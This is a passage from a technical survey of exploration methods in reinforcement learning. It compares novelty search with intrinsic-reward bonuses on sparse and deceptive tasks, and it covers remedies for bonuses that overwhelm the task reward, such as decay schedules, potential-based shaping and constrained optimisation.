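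The decoy has no effect on novelty search, which ignores the task reward. Training on the bonus alone, as Burda and colleagues did with RND, also makes an agent immune to the decoy, but the agent then ignores useful task rewards too. Conti and colleagues added the task reward to novelty search. In one version, the score starts as pure task reward, and the weight on novelty rises by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best result. With either method, the designer can therefore choose whether to use the task reward.

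### Stepping stones that are skills

If a large reward waits at the end of the corridor, the agent collects it on its first complete walk and the decoy soon stops mattering. Suppose instead that the corridor ends at a door with a stiff handle that the agent has to turn and push at the same time. Failed attempts leave the agent in cell 20, so they bring no more reward than standing still. The agent has to learn the movement before the decoy becomes more rewarding than trying the door.

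State bonuses reward stepping stones that are states, such as cells, rooms and screens. They can miss a skill, such as turning a handle, because the agent can practise it without reaching a new state. They can also miss the order of actions. Suppose a robot plays two drums and its state records only which drum it is striking. The patterns left-left-right-right and left-right-left-right visit the same states equally often, so they earn the same total bonus if the bonuses stay fixed during the episode and there is no discounting. Novelty search can compare the patterns strike by strike and find that they differ in two of the four strikes.

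A designer could include recent strikes in the state, so that each pattern becomes a separate state. Four strikes give only 16 histories, but 20 give 1,048,576, the number of possible sequences of choices in the corridor. With a count over complete histories, nearly every attempt would register as new, so the count would give little guidance.

A walking robot's balance is a similar case. A count bonus would reward unusual postures during a fall, much as Lehman and Stanley's novelty search rewards new ways of falling. But the robot starts every run upright, so upright postures quickly become familiar. If the state records only posture, staying up for another second reaches nothing new. Novelty search has the same problem if its behaviour characterisation leaves out how long the robot stayed up.

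Bonuses can still teach skills indirectly. In the corridor, an agent that improves its reliability from 80% to 95% per cell raises its chance of reaching cell 20 from 1.4% to 38%. No cell is new, but the agent collects more bonuses from the later ones, and the policy gradient strengthens the choices that got it there. This works when a skill soon leads to unfamiliar states, but less well when the benefit comes much later. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, RND agents rarely learned to save two keys for the last doors.

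*Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN) rewards skills more directly. It gives the policy a random label at the start of each run, then rewards it for reaching states that reveal the label and for otherwise varying its actions. One network can then learn many behaviours, somewhat like a population. But the score still depends on states, so it cannot distinguish the two drum patterns.

Viteri and colleagues analysed DIAYN in an environment with five states, where one opening action reveals how the environment works and the others reveal nothing about it. The policies that maximise DIAYN's objective take the revealing action at most half the time. In a separate three-state example with a reward for spreading visits across states, all the best policies go to a randomly chosen state that reveals nothing and stay there. Both examples are hand-built and the results hold only for policies that maximise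 the objective exactly, but they show that visiting varied states need not bring useful knowledge.

### What a single policy forgets

Conti and colleagues extend Stanton and Clune's maze example to a cross whose four arms require swimming, climbing, walking on sand and walking on ice. A single agent has to store all four skills in one set of weights. If it explores the arms one after another, it may retain only the last skill. If it goes a little further into each arm in turn, it may have to relearn each skill almost from scratch whenever it returns.

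With a population, a different agent can specialise in each arm, and a designer can later train one network to copy them all. Conti and colleagues did not test this advantage. They do not claim that populations are better for the same amount of computation, since four specialists have to share the training time a single agent would get.

Once a lifelong bonus has faded, it gives the agent no reason to relearn a forgotten route, even if something valuable lies just beyond it. This problem is called detachment, and archive-based exploration addresses it by saving promising states and returning to them. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) reports a related failure, in which a PPO agent with an RND bonus reached the end of one of two corridors and didn't go back to explore the other.

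Novelty search can lose its stepping stones too. *Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the program uses the archive only to compute novelty scores and creates new candidates only from the current population. When the last robot that can walk a certain corridor drops out of the population, its skill is lost. If the archive still contains its behaviour, any later robot that walks the same corridor gets a lower novelty score.

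One response is to give the policy more memory, as Stanton and Clune did with their grid of visited tiles. A policy that received the visit counts as input could similarly use them to choose a corridor that still had a large bonus, but this wouldn't restore a forgotten skill.

An episodic bonus does give the agent a reason to relearn the skill. Hou and colleagues divide these bonuses into two kinds. Count-based bonuses, such as Stanton and Clune's, require too much computation when states are large and random. Similarity-based bonuses reward the agent according to the distance between its current state and those it has already visited. This distance can be, for example, the difference between the lists of numbers that represent two states, or the time it takes to get from one state to the other.

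In the corridor, a bonus of 0.5 for the first visit to each cell in an episode gives the agent 10 for every complete walk, however often it has made that walk before. A complete walk therefore always gives more reward than taking the decoy of 1, but it also gives more than collecting a real prize of 5 in a side room if doing so ends the episode early.

*Position* (2024) studies another remedy, starting episodes in states the agent has explored little, with or without a bonus. If the agent can start in cell 15, it doesn't need to remember the way there to explore cell 16. This requires a simulator or another way to place the agent in a chosen state.

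Agarwal and colleagues store earlier policies instead, and their method needs only the ordinary starting point. Each round of their algorithm, Policy Cover-Policy Gradient (PC-PG), works as follows:

1. The program picks one of the earlier policies at random and runs it for a random number of steps.
2. The new policy takes over from wherever the old one has got to.
3. The program trains the new policy on the task reward plus a bonus for state-action pairs that the earlier policies, taken together, rarely reach.
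4. It adds the new policy to the store.

The old policies never change, so they can still take the agent to places the new one no longer reaches. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the bonus for a rare pair is 1/(1 − γ), the largest return that task rewards between 0 and 1 can produce. With γ = 0.99 this is 100, which outweighs a decoy of 1 as long as the agent can learn to reach a rare pair. A pair's bonus drops to zero once the earlier policies have covered it well enough.

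Agarwal and colleagues prove that in problems with finitely many states and actions, the number of samples PC-PG needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Ordinary policy gradients that always start in the same state can need exponentially many samples. The guarantee for PC-PG also covers some problems with infinitely many states, but not neural networks in general. The drawback is that PC-PG has to store and run many policies.

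### Selection and expansion

Chenu and colleagues compare novelty search with motion planning, the part of robotics that finds a path for a machine from one configuration to another. They describe both as selection-expansion algorithms, which keep an archive of samples and repeatedly select an earlier sample, then expand from it by making a small change to produce a new one.

There are two common ways to select samples. One favours samples far from their neighbours, as novelty search and the motion planner Expansive Spaces Trees do. The other draws a random point in the space and picks the nearest sample. Goal exploration processes, which also search for diverse behaviour, work this way, as do Rapidly-exploring Random Trees in motion planning.

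Suppose the space is a line from 0 to 10 with samples at 1, 2 and 6. If each sample's chance of being chosen is proportional to the distance to its nearest neighbour, the chances are 17%, 17% and 67%. If the program instead draws a random point and chooses the nearest sample, each sample's chance is the share of the line closest to it, which gives 15%, 25% and 60%. Both methods favour the isolated sample at 6. Drawing random points requires knowing the limits of the space, but it means that every large empty region raises the chance of choosing the samples next to it.

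A motion planner expands its search by returning to a configuration it has already reached and trying a random movement from there, whereas novelty search selects a candidate by its behaviour but changes its network weights. This works as intended only if small changes in the weights cause small changes in behaviour. Neural networks can break this condition. Long runs can too, because small differences accumulate and one robot may hit a wall that another just misses.

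Chenu and colleagues tested the idea in two environments. In the first, a simulated robot arm threw a ball after a single step of control, so small weight changes moved the landing point only slightly. Goal exploration spread over the reachable area faster than novelty search, just as random trees had spread faster than Expansive Spaces Trees in their test of the two planners. In the second, an agent moved through a maze for 50 steps without seeing the walls. Many altered copies of a candidate got stuck at the first wall, so the further the candidate had got through the maze, the further its copies ended up from it. Here novelty search overtook goal exploration and explored the whole maze in about 2,500 generations, by which time goal exploration had covered about 90% of it. Both did better than choosing weights at random.

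Chenu and colleagues attribute the difference to the way novelty search discards candidates. It keeps only the most novel ones, which in the maze were those that had gone furthest. Goal exploration keeps every candidate, and it kept selecting ones stuck in familiar areas. Discarding candidates can therefore help a search get through a single bottleneck, but it risks losing a skill the search needs later.

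Suppose a novelty search candidate in the corridor stores one choice for each cell, and each mutation reverses each choice with probability 0.1. A mutated copy of a candidate that has reached cell 5 keeps all four earlier choices with probability 0.66, while a mutated copy of one that has reached cell 16 keeps all 15 with probability 0.21. An agent trained on a bonus can walk to cell 16 and try a random action there without changing its earlier choices. Its exploration therefore expands in the space of states, as a motion planner's does, although later gradient updates may still disturb those choices.

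The agent has much less to select from, because it can expand only from places its current policy still reaches. PC-PG supplies the missing archive by storing policies and choosing among them. In the experiments with neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues set the probability of choosing each policy so that together the policies covered the states as widely as possible. This favors policies that reach places the others don't.

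## Experiments on sparse and deceptive tasks

The corridor example suggests that a bonus should help an agent find a sparse reward, but that a deceptive reward, which novelty search would ignore, may outweigh the bonus. Testing this requires training both methods on a deceptive task under the same conditions. Most published experiments change several things at once, such as the learner, the amount of training and the designer's description of behaviour, so we can't conclude from a higher score alone that novelty caused it.

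### Two tasks built to deceive

Conti and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, first on open ground and then with a small three-sided enclosure a short distance in front of it. In the second task the reward was the distance travelled forwards. A humanoid that walks straight ahead enters the enclosure and has to walk back out before it can get any further.

They used evolution strategies, which move a network's weights towards the random alterations that score best. They compared four ways of scoring an alteration, with ten runs each.

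| Score | Open ground | With the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | High reward | Stuck in the enclosure in every run |
| Novelty only | Learned to walk, with lower reward | Avoided the enclosure but made slow progress |
| Average of reward and novelty | About the same as novelty only | Better than reward only or novelty only |
| Reward, plus novelty when progress stops | About the same as reward only | Walked in, got out again and earned the most |

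The three versions with novelty also had another advantage over the reward-only version. Each kept five policies with one shared archive, and the program chose which policy to update with a probability proportional to its novelty. If four policies are in the enclosure with a novelty of 1 each and the fifth has found a way around it and scores 6, the fifth gets 60% of the updates. The gain could therefore come from novelty, from having five attempts, or from both. Five policies trained on reward alone would probably all have ended up in the enclosure, since all ten reward-only runs did, so novelty must have contributed. Conti and colleagues did not test a group of five reward-only policies and left the question to future work.

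The measure of behaviour was the humanoid's final position, which suits a task about covering ground. On open ground, however, the novelty-only policies earned less reward because the reward also depended on things such as energy use, which final position does not capture.

Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024), in *BEACON*, tested novelty search on a maze with a deceptive reward. A policy has 300 steps to steer a ball to a goal, and its reward is the share of the initial distance that it closes:

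reward = (distance at start − distance at end) / distance at start

If the ball starts 10 units from the goal and stops behind a wall 2 units away from it, the reward is 0.8. If it takes the right detour but runs out of time 14 units from the goal, the reward is −0.4. A search guided by this reward therefore favors getting stuck behind the wall over taking the detour.

BEACON is a version of novelty search for problems where every trial is expensive. The policy is a simple formula with only 8 adjustable numbers. BEACON fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that predicts where the ball will end up for any setting of those numbers and how uncertain the prediction is. It then repeats four steps:

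1. It draws one plausible version of the model at random.
2. It looks for the 8 numbers whose predicted end position is farthest, on average, from the 10 nearest earlier end positions.
3. It runs that policy once.
4. It adds the result to the data and refits the model.

Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson ran each method 20 times, and only BEACON solved the maze in all 20 runs. The other methods included older forms of novelty search and expected improvement, a standard method that models the reward and tries the policy expected to raise it most. The paper shows the other methods' rewards only in a chart and does not state how many runs each of them solved, so the size of the difference is hard to tell.

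BEACON and expected improvement both use a Gaussian process, but BEACON looks for new end positions while expected improvement looks for higher reward, so the comparison suggests that seeking novelty helped. The older forms of novelty search also looked for new end positions but did not solve the maze every time, so BEACON's reliability comes partly from its model. This matters when a method is limited to a few hundred trials, whereas Lehman and Stanley allowed 250,000 in their mazes.

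It is unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks, which have thousands or millions of weights instead of 8. Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson also warn that the model can smooth over abrupt changes. If only a very narrow range of settings gets the ball through a gap and no earlier trial gives evidence of that range, BEACON can find it only by luck.

### Traps that catch only some learners

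Conti and colleagues also ran experiments on 12 Atari games. In five of them, evolution strategies trained on the score alone stopped improving early. The clearest case is *Seaquest*, where the submarine sank to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. Surfacing means giving up points for a while, but it lets the game continue.

With novelty alone, the agent learned to surface in all five runs but scored only slightly more points, since nothing rewarded it for shooting well. Averaging reward and novelty more than doubled the score. The version that adds novelty when progress stops remained stuck, because its weight on novelty rose too slowly to exceed 0.2 in a 200-generation run. When Conti and colleagues let the weight change every 10 generations instead of every 50, the agent no longer got stuck.

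The table shows median scores for the five games, alongside published scores for two gradient-trained agents. One is DQN, which uses Q-learning with a deep network and explores by occasionally acting at random. The other is A3C with Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count bonus.

| Game | Reward only | Novelty only | Reward and novelty | DQN | A3C with pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 872 | 806 | 877 | 10,564 | 5,992 |
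| *Freeway* | 31 | 23 | 32 | 31 | 27 |
| *Frostbite* | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 1,000 | 507 |
| *Q\*bert* | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 11,241 | 15,805 |
| *Seaquest* | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 4,163 | 2,274 |

Adding novelty to the reward raised the score in all five games, but only slightly in *Beam Rider* and *Freeway*. DQN had no novelty bonus and used about a tenth of the experience (200 million frames against 2 billion), but it scored higher than any of the evolutionary agents in three games, including *Seaquest*. However, the evolutionary agents trained in about two hours because they ran on many processors at once, while the gradient-trained agents took a day or more.

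DQN's score suggests that the trap in *Seaquest* affects evolution strategies more than Q-learning. An evolution strategy evaluates a network by its score for the whole game, so a slightly altered network that surfaces clumsily scores lower. Q-learning can learn separately that surfacing is a good action when air is low. Conti and colleagues note that an earlier team using evolution strategies did not fall into this trap, so the settings matter too. Whether a reward is deceptive therefore depends partly on which small changes a learner can make and how it evaluates them.

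Novelty may also get too much credit in *Seaquest*, because Conti and colleagues' measure of novelty favours longer games. A submarine that surfaces survives longer, so the novelty score may partly have rewarded survival.

A per-step bonus can also teach an agent to surface. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015) gave a DQN agent a prediction-error bonus on 14 Atari games. In what appears to be the same game, the model was poor at predicting the effects of resurfacing, so the agent received a large bonus for it and eventually learned to resurface at the right time. The paper also reports that after a dramatic change in the environment, the model was wrong about almost everything, so nearly every state received the same bonus and the bonus no longer guided exploration.

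Novelty alone beat reward alone in only two of the 12 games. None of the evolutionary agents scored a point in the sparse-reward game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but A3C with pseudo-counts did.

### One bonus with two learners

*Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues, 2022) tests both novelty search and a gradient-trained bonus on three mazes and three simulated control tasks (catching a ball in a cup, turning an object with a robot finger, and stacking a box). The agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal, and the reward is larger the sooner it gets there. In the mazes, the reward is 1 − t/T, where t is the number of steps taken and T the number allowed. These rewards are sparse but not deceptive, since no reward leads the agent in the wrong direction before it first reaches the goal.

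Le Tolguenec and colleagues tested the prediction-error bonus from the intrinsic curiosity module in two learners. Their own method, Curiosity-ES, sums the errors over each run and uses the total as the score in an evolution strategy. TD3, which is trained by gradients on stored experience, receives the error as a reward at each step. They also tested novelty search with the same evolution strategy, as well as four other evolutionary methods that look for diverse behaviour. One of these, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best policy found for each cell.

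| Method | Mazes where it found the reward | Control tasks where it found the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-ES | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Novelty search with an evolution strategy | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MAP-Elites | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| TD3 with a prediction-error bonus | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| CMAME, a variant of MAP-Elites | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Novelty search with local competition | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
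| AURORA, which learns its own description of behaviour | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Curiosity-ES and TD3 used the same kind of bonus, so the bonus alone can't explain why TD3 failed on four tasks. Le Tolguenec and colleagues found that the curiosity module learned to predict the environment faster than TD3 explored it. The bonus then became small and constant, which left TD3 to explore by random actions. The researchers adjusted the learning rates by hand to slow the module down. TD3 reached the goal in only one maze and later lost the ability to do so. They suspect this was because most of its stored experience contained no reward.

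An evolution strategy explores by altering the network's weights, which can change behavior consistently throughout a run. A robot with altered weights may turn left at every wall, whereas one that adds random noise to its actions mostly wobbles around its usual path. This kind of exploration seems to have mattered a great deal in Curiosity-ES. Until a policy finds the reward, the score gives 80% of the weight to random numbers and 20% to curiosity. If both parts vary equally, the score's correlation with curiosity is only about 0.24. On the control tasks, Le Tolguenec and colleagues also tried a score based on curiosity alone and report similar exploration. Either a weak curiosity signal is enough, or the random changes to the network's weights do much of the exploring.

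Novelty search also had the advantage of a behaviour characterisation chosen by the designer, which TD3 and Curiosity-ES did not have. In the mazes, this was the robot's final position and velocity, which left out 32 distance sensors that don't matter for the task. When Le Tolguenec and colleagues used the whole final state instead, novelty search covered fewer positions, and in one maze its coverage seemed to level off below the level it had reached with position and velocity alone.

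Novelty search spread its final positions evenly and found the goal early, but then often stopped finding faster routes, while Curiosity-ES kept improving. Curiosity-ES rarely ended a run in the repetitive middle of the snake-shaped maze, because its curiosity module could already predict corridors that looked like earlier ones. This saves time when the corridors are unimportant, but a stepping stone that looks familiar also gets little reward.

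The result is weak evidence against gradient-trained bonuses in general, because the study used only one gradient-based learner, which collected one run per update, and the study's designers were promoting an evolutionary alternative. By contrast, RND explored much of *Montezuma's Revenge* with a policy-gradient learner and many parallel copies of the game.

### Exploring without a task reward

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, removed the task reward altogether, so their experiments test how widely an agent explores and not whether it can resist a deceptive reward. Their method, C-TeC, learns two functions much like those of the goal-conditioned agent described above, so that φ(s,a) lies close to ψ(s_f) when the later state s_f tends to follow. The bonus is the distance between them for a later state that the agent did reach:

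r = ‖φ(s,a) − ψ(s_f)‖

The program picks s_f at random from the rest of the episode, and nearer states are more likely. If the learned functions are perfect, the average bonus equals

−Σ p(s_f|s,a) log [ p(s_f|s,a) / p(s_f) ]

where the sum runs over possible later states, p(s_f|s,a) is the probability of each after this action, and p(s_f) is its overall probability in the agent's past experience.

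Suppose the agent has spent equal time in four rooms. If an action always leads to the same room, its average bonus is −log₂ 4 = −2 bits. The average is −1 if the action leads to two of the rooms equally often, and 0 if it leads to all four equally often. The agent therefore prefers places where its future is hard to predict, such as a junction. A fifth room that the agent has never entered adds nothing to this bonus. In this idealised form, the agent finds new places only because it keeps returning to points from which it can reach many places. Once it finds a new room, that room becomes part of its experience and the bonuses change.

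The noisy TV doesn't attract the agent in Mohamed and colleagues' test. If the noise is drawn afresh from the same distribution at every step, it doesn't help predict which states follow which, so it doesn't change the comparison between φ and ψ.

C-TeC was tested by training agents with no task reward and counting how many distinct places each one reached. A simulated ant explored a large maze, and a humanoid explored a U-shaped one. For a robot arm moving a cube between bins, the count covered the cube's positions instead. C-TeC covered more positions than RND, the intrinsic curiosity module and APT, a bonus that rewards states far from their nearest neighbours in a learned representation. APT's reward is close to novelty search's score, but it applies to single states. The humanoid learned to jump over the maze wall only when trained with C-TeC.

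Mohamed and colleagues also used Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, and added up the success rates for its achievements. This is closer to a test of stepping stones, because players must gather materials before they can craft a tool. C-TeC unlocked more achievements than RND, the curiosity module or E3B (an episodic bonus), without any reward for the achievements themselves.

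The comparison with ETD is less clear. ETD is a 2025 method that rewards an agent for reaching states that take a long time to get to from those it has already visited in the episode. C-TeC and ETD did about equally well with the ant. C-TeC did better with the humanoid, though its results varied more, and ETD did better with the robot arm. C-TeC did much better in Crafter, the game on which Craftax-Classic is based. Mohamed and colleagues tried several settings for C-TeC and reported the best overall, but used the published settings for ETD, so the comparison favours C-TeC.

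They suggest that RND and the curiosity module fall behind because their bonuses approach zero once the agent has covered its surroundings, while C-TeC's does not. If so, C-TeC's advantage comes from a longer-lasting signal and a preference for places with many possible futures, not from a better measure of novelty.

### The bonuses under equal conditions

New bonuses usually appear with a new learner, more training or different settings. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* by adding each bonus to the same learner, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and training every agent for 200 million frames. They tested pseudo-counts with two density models, the intrinsic curiosity module and RND. They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it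 rates highest but sometimes acts at random (1% of the time after an initial period). They chose each bonus's settings by its performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* and kept them for the other games.

| Games | Result compared with ε-greedy |
|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Every bonus helped |
| *Freeway*, *Solaris*, *Venture*, *Private Eye* | No visible benefit from the bonuses |
| *Gravitar* | ε-greedy did clearly better than the bonuses |
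| *Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Space Invaders* | Pseudo-counts did worse, while RND and the curiosity module did about as well |
| *Seaquest* | Pseudo-counts did not do worse, and RND and the curiosity module did about as well |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ε-greedy did badly, while agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points. The oldest method, pseudo-counts with a simple density model, reached about 5,000 and matched the newer ones. The same bonus had scored lower with an earlier form of Q-learning, and Taïga and colleagues attribute such improvements mostly to the stronger learning algorithm.

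The second and third rows of the table matter most, because these games also have a reputation for hard exploration, which they got because DQN with ε-greedy could not score well on them. Rainbow narrowed the gap without any bonus, so Taïga and colleagues suggest that progress on these games may have come from learners that are better at identifying which actions led to a reward. As in *Seaquest*, how hard a game is to explore depends partly on the learner.

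Rainbow's original exploration method gave the most consistent results across all the games. It adds learned random noise to the network's weights instead of adding a bonus to the reward, so it doesn't change the agent's objective. However, it did not do especially well in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The full version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), concludes that recent gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* may come more from changes in architecture than from better exploration, and that good results in a single game may have hidden how slow progress was.

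This study seriously challenges claims based on one game, but it has limits. RND's best-known results took nearly 2 billion frames, about ten times as many as the study used. Taïga and colleagues also left out RND's other components, such as the bonus return that continues past game over. They say these components were critical to RND's original performance, though the components might help other bonuses too. Rainbow learns from stored experience, and pseudo-counts had worked much better with such a learner than with A3C, so the study does not show how the bonuses would compare in a policy-gradient learner.

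More recent papers have tested RND and the curiosity module again, but often as baselines for a new bonus, as Mohamed and colleagues did in 2026. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described above repeats Taïga and colleagues' design, which used one learner and one set of settings across both easy and hard games.

### Novelty search against a gradient-trained bonus

None of these studies directly compares novelty search with a gradient-trained bonus on the same deceptive task under the same conditions. Two experiments come close, with opposite results.

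Le Tolguenec and colleagues kept the conditions similar but used sparse tasks. Novelty search found the reward in five of six tasks and TD3 with a bonus found it in two, though TD3 may have been a poor match for the bonus. Conti and colleagues included games with traps, but their scores for A3C with pseudo-counts come from another team, which trained with a tenth of the experience. A3C with the bonus beat pure novelty search in all five of those games, but beat the average of reward and novelty in only two. Its largest wins, in *Beam Rider* and *Q\*bert*, probably have little to do with the bonus, since DQN also scored about ten times as much there as the evolutionary agents.

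Neither result shows whether a bonus can get a gradient-trained policy out of a trap that novelty search avoids. The humanoid's enclosure would be a good test, because evolution strategies using reward alone got stuck there in every run. The test would require training a policy-gradient learner on the same reward, with and without a bonus for unfamiliar positions. The run without the bonus is essential, because the task is not deceptive for that learner if the agent walks around the enclosure on reward alone.

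## When the bonus competes with the task

In the corridor with a decoy, the bonus was too small and the agent stopped exploring too early. A bonus can also be too large. The agent trains on the sum of task reward and bonus, so even after it can reach the goal, it may get a higher return by staying away.

### Wandering against finishing

Suppose that reaching a goal pays R and ends the episode, and that every step before that pays a steady bonus b. An agent that wanders forever has a return of b + γb + γ²b + …, which equals b/(1 − γ). An agent that walks straight to a goal d steps away collects the bonus on the way and then the reward:

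b(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ) + γᵈR

Subtracting the second return from the first leaves γᵈ × (b/(1 − γ) − R). The factor γᵈ is always positive, so the distance to the goal doesn't affect which option is better. Wandering wins whenever

b > (1 − γ)R

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the threshold is 0.01. If the bonus is 0.02, wandering returns 2, while an agent ten steps from the goal gets only about 1.10 by going there. With γ = 0.999, the threshold drops to 0.001. Designers often raise γ when rewards are far away, which is also when they most want a bonus.

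A lifelong count bonus of 0.1/√n falls to 0.01 at the hundredth visit to a state, so it eventually stops competing with the goal. In a maze of 1,000 cells, though, 100 visits to each cell take about 100,000 steps. An episodic bonus resets every episode, and a prediction-error bonus at a source of noise may never fall that low.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, measured this effect in a small grid world. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that pays 1, within 640 steps. Its bonus is α/n, where n is the number of visits to the current tile in this episode, and turning on the spot counts as another visit. For an agent about to step onto the goal, one more turn is worthwhile if

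α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ

This condition never holds with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, but with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995 it holds for the first three extra turns on a new tile. Accordingly, the trained agents took 37 steps on average to finish in the first setting and 62 in the second. The best average of any method was about 36 steps.

### Bonuses that depend only on the state

Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, reward an agent for reaching states similar to those in an expert's demonstrations. In an appendix, they claim to prove that a bonus that depends only on the state never changes which policies are best. They split each policy's value into a task part and a bonus part, and argue that the bonus part can't change the ranking of policies because the bonus doesn't depend on actions.

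The wandering example contradicts this, because its bonus is the same in every state before the goal and still makes wandering the best policy. The mistake is ignoring that actions determine which states the agent visits and for how long. The total bonus can therefore differ between policies even though the bonus formula doesn't include the action. A constant bonus is harmless only if no policy can change the length of the episode.

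A chain of six states in the same appendix also contradicts the claim. The first three states give a bonus of 1 at each visit. The last gives a bonus of 1 and a task reward of 10, then ends the episode. Malomgré and Simoens warn that the agent may get stuck among the early states, which they treat as a pitfall of learning. But with γ = 0.99, the discount in their experiments, moving back and forth between the first two states gives a return of 100, compared with about 13 for going to the end. Getting stuck is therefore the best policy for the combined reward, and better training would not fix it.

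In the main text, Malomgré and Simoens add the condition that the bonus must decay to 0. The conclusion then holds, because the agent ends up training on the task reward alone.

### Fading the bonus out

The simplest remedy is to reduce the weight of the bonus on a schedule. Malomgré and Simoens multiply it at every step by a number slightly below 1, between 0.999995 and 0.999999 in their tests, so the weight halves every 139,000 to 693,000 steps. PIES, a 2022 method that Forbes and colleagues describe, reduces the weight to exactly zero. In both cases the final objective is the task reward, although the policy may keep behavior it learned earlier.

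The drawback of a decaying bonus is that exploration stops at a set time, whether or not the agent has found the goal. Suppose the bonus starts at 0.1 and halves every million steps. It falls below the threshold of 0.01 after about 3.3 million steps, which is good if the agent already knows the way to the goal. If the agent needs 10 million steps to get near the goal, the bonus by then is about 0.0001, which gives the agent little incentive to explore further.

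Malomgré and Simoens could base the fade rate on their expert's performance, using a fast fade for a poor expert and a slow one for a good expert. The designer of a novelty bonus has no similar guide, because the right schedule depends on how long the goal takes to find.

### Potential-based shaping

A different approach is to design the bonus so that no behaviour can accumulate it. Ng, Harada and Russell worked this out in 1999, and Malomgré and Simoens cite their theorem, but it covers a narrower class of bonuses than those that depend only on the state. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

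F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose room A has potential 0 and room B has potential 1, with γ = 0.99. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.99, and moving back gives a penalty of 1. Discounted by one step, the penalty is 0.99, so the round trip adds up to zero. Forbes and colleagues recall a bicycle-riding robot whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal, but it learned to ride in small circles instead. With a potential, the penalties for the half of the circle that leads away from the goal cancel the rewards for the other half.

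The same cancellation happens along any path. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so over an endless run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the episode ends, the last state's potential also remains, and designers remove it by setting it to zero.

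Novelty bonuses don't have this form, because they depend on what the agent has seen before. Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on any variables, including the whole history of training. They then turn an ordinary bonus into a potential-based one as follows:

1. The program pays the bonus as usual at every step except the last.
2. At the last step, it subtracts all the bonuses from that episode, scaled up to undo the discounting.

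With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at the start of an episode leads to a deduction of 0.1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.27, a hundred steps later, so the two cancel when discounted to the start. Forbes and colleagues prove that such deductions leave the best policies unchanged in tasks whose episodes end, provided the bonus doesn't depend on future actions. The intrinsic curiosity module and RND meet that condition, but most forms of empowerment don't.

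This guarantee creates a problem for exploration, because an agent that predicts its return accurately has no reason to collect bonuses that always add up to zero. The method encourages exploration only while the agent has learned about the bonuses but not yet about the deduction that cancels them. Forbes and colleagues rely on this delay, but they note that in easy settings the agent may learn to ignore the bonus too early.

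They therefore tested versions that subtract each bonus from the reward one or ten steps after adding it, and versions that also subtract the average bonus first, so that adding a bonus doesn't always raise the reward and removing it doesn't always lower it. The table shows results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting where the plain bonus caused the most stalling.

| Bonus | Steps of training until the agent reliably finished | Average episode length afterwards |
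|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 635 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | Never | 635 |
| Deducted at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Deducted after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Deducted after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

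All the deducted versions have the same best policies as the task, but one never learned to finish and another still took about 15 steps too many. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find one of those policies. Each row seems to come from a single training run with 16 copies of the environment, so small differences between rows mean little. The grid world is also small, so the results are only weak evidence about whether a deducted bonus can lead an agent through a long series of rooms.

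### Constrained optimisation

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) leave the bonus unchanged and adjust the weight of the task reward relative to it. Among the policies that earn as much task reward as possible, they look for the one with the highest sum of task reward and bonus. This rules out a policy that wanders forever, because it earns no task reward.

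Nobody knows the highest possible task reward in advance. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), therefore trains two policies. The task policy maximises the task reward alone, and the mixed policy maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

where α now sets the extra weight on the task. The program adjusts it by

α ← α − η(J_mixed − J_task)

where η is a step size and each J is an estimate of that policy's expected task return. If the mixed policy earns 0.2 and the task policy 0.7, α rises by half of η. In the wandering example, the threshold for the bonus becomes (1 − γ)(1 + α)R, so with γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a bonus of 0.05 no longer makes wandering the better choice once α reaches 4. If neither policy has found any task reward, the difference is zero and α stays where it is.

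The two policies take turns collecting episodes, and each learns from the other's episodes. This saves data but works only while they behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far apart an update can move them.

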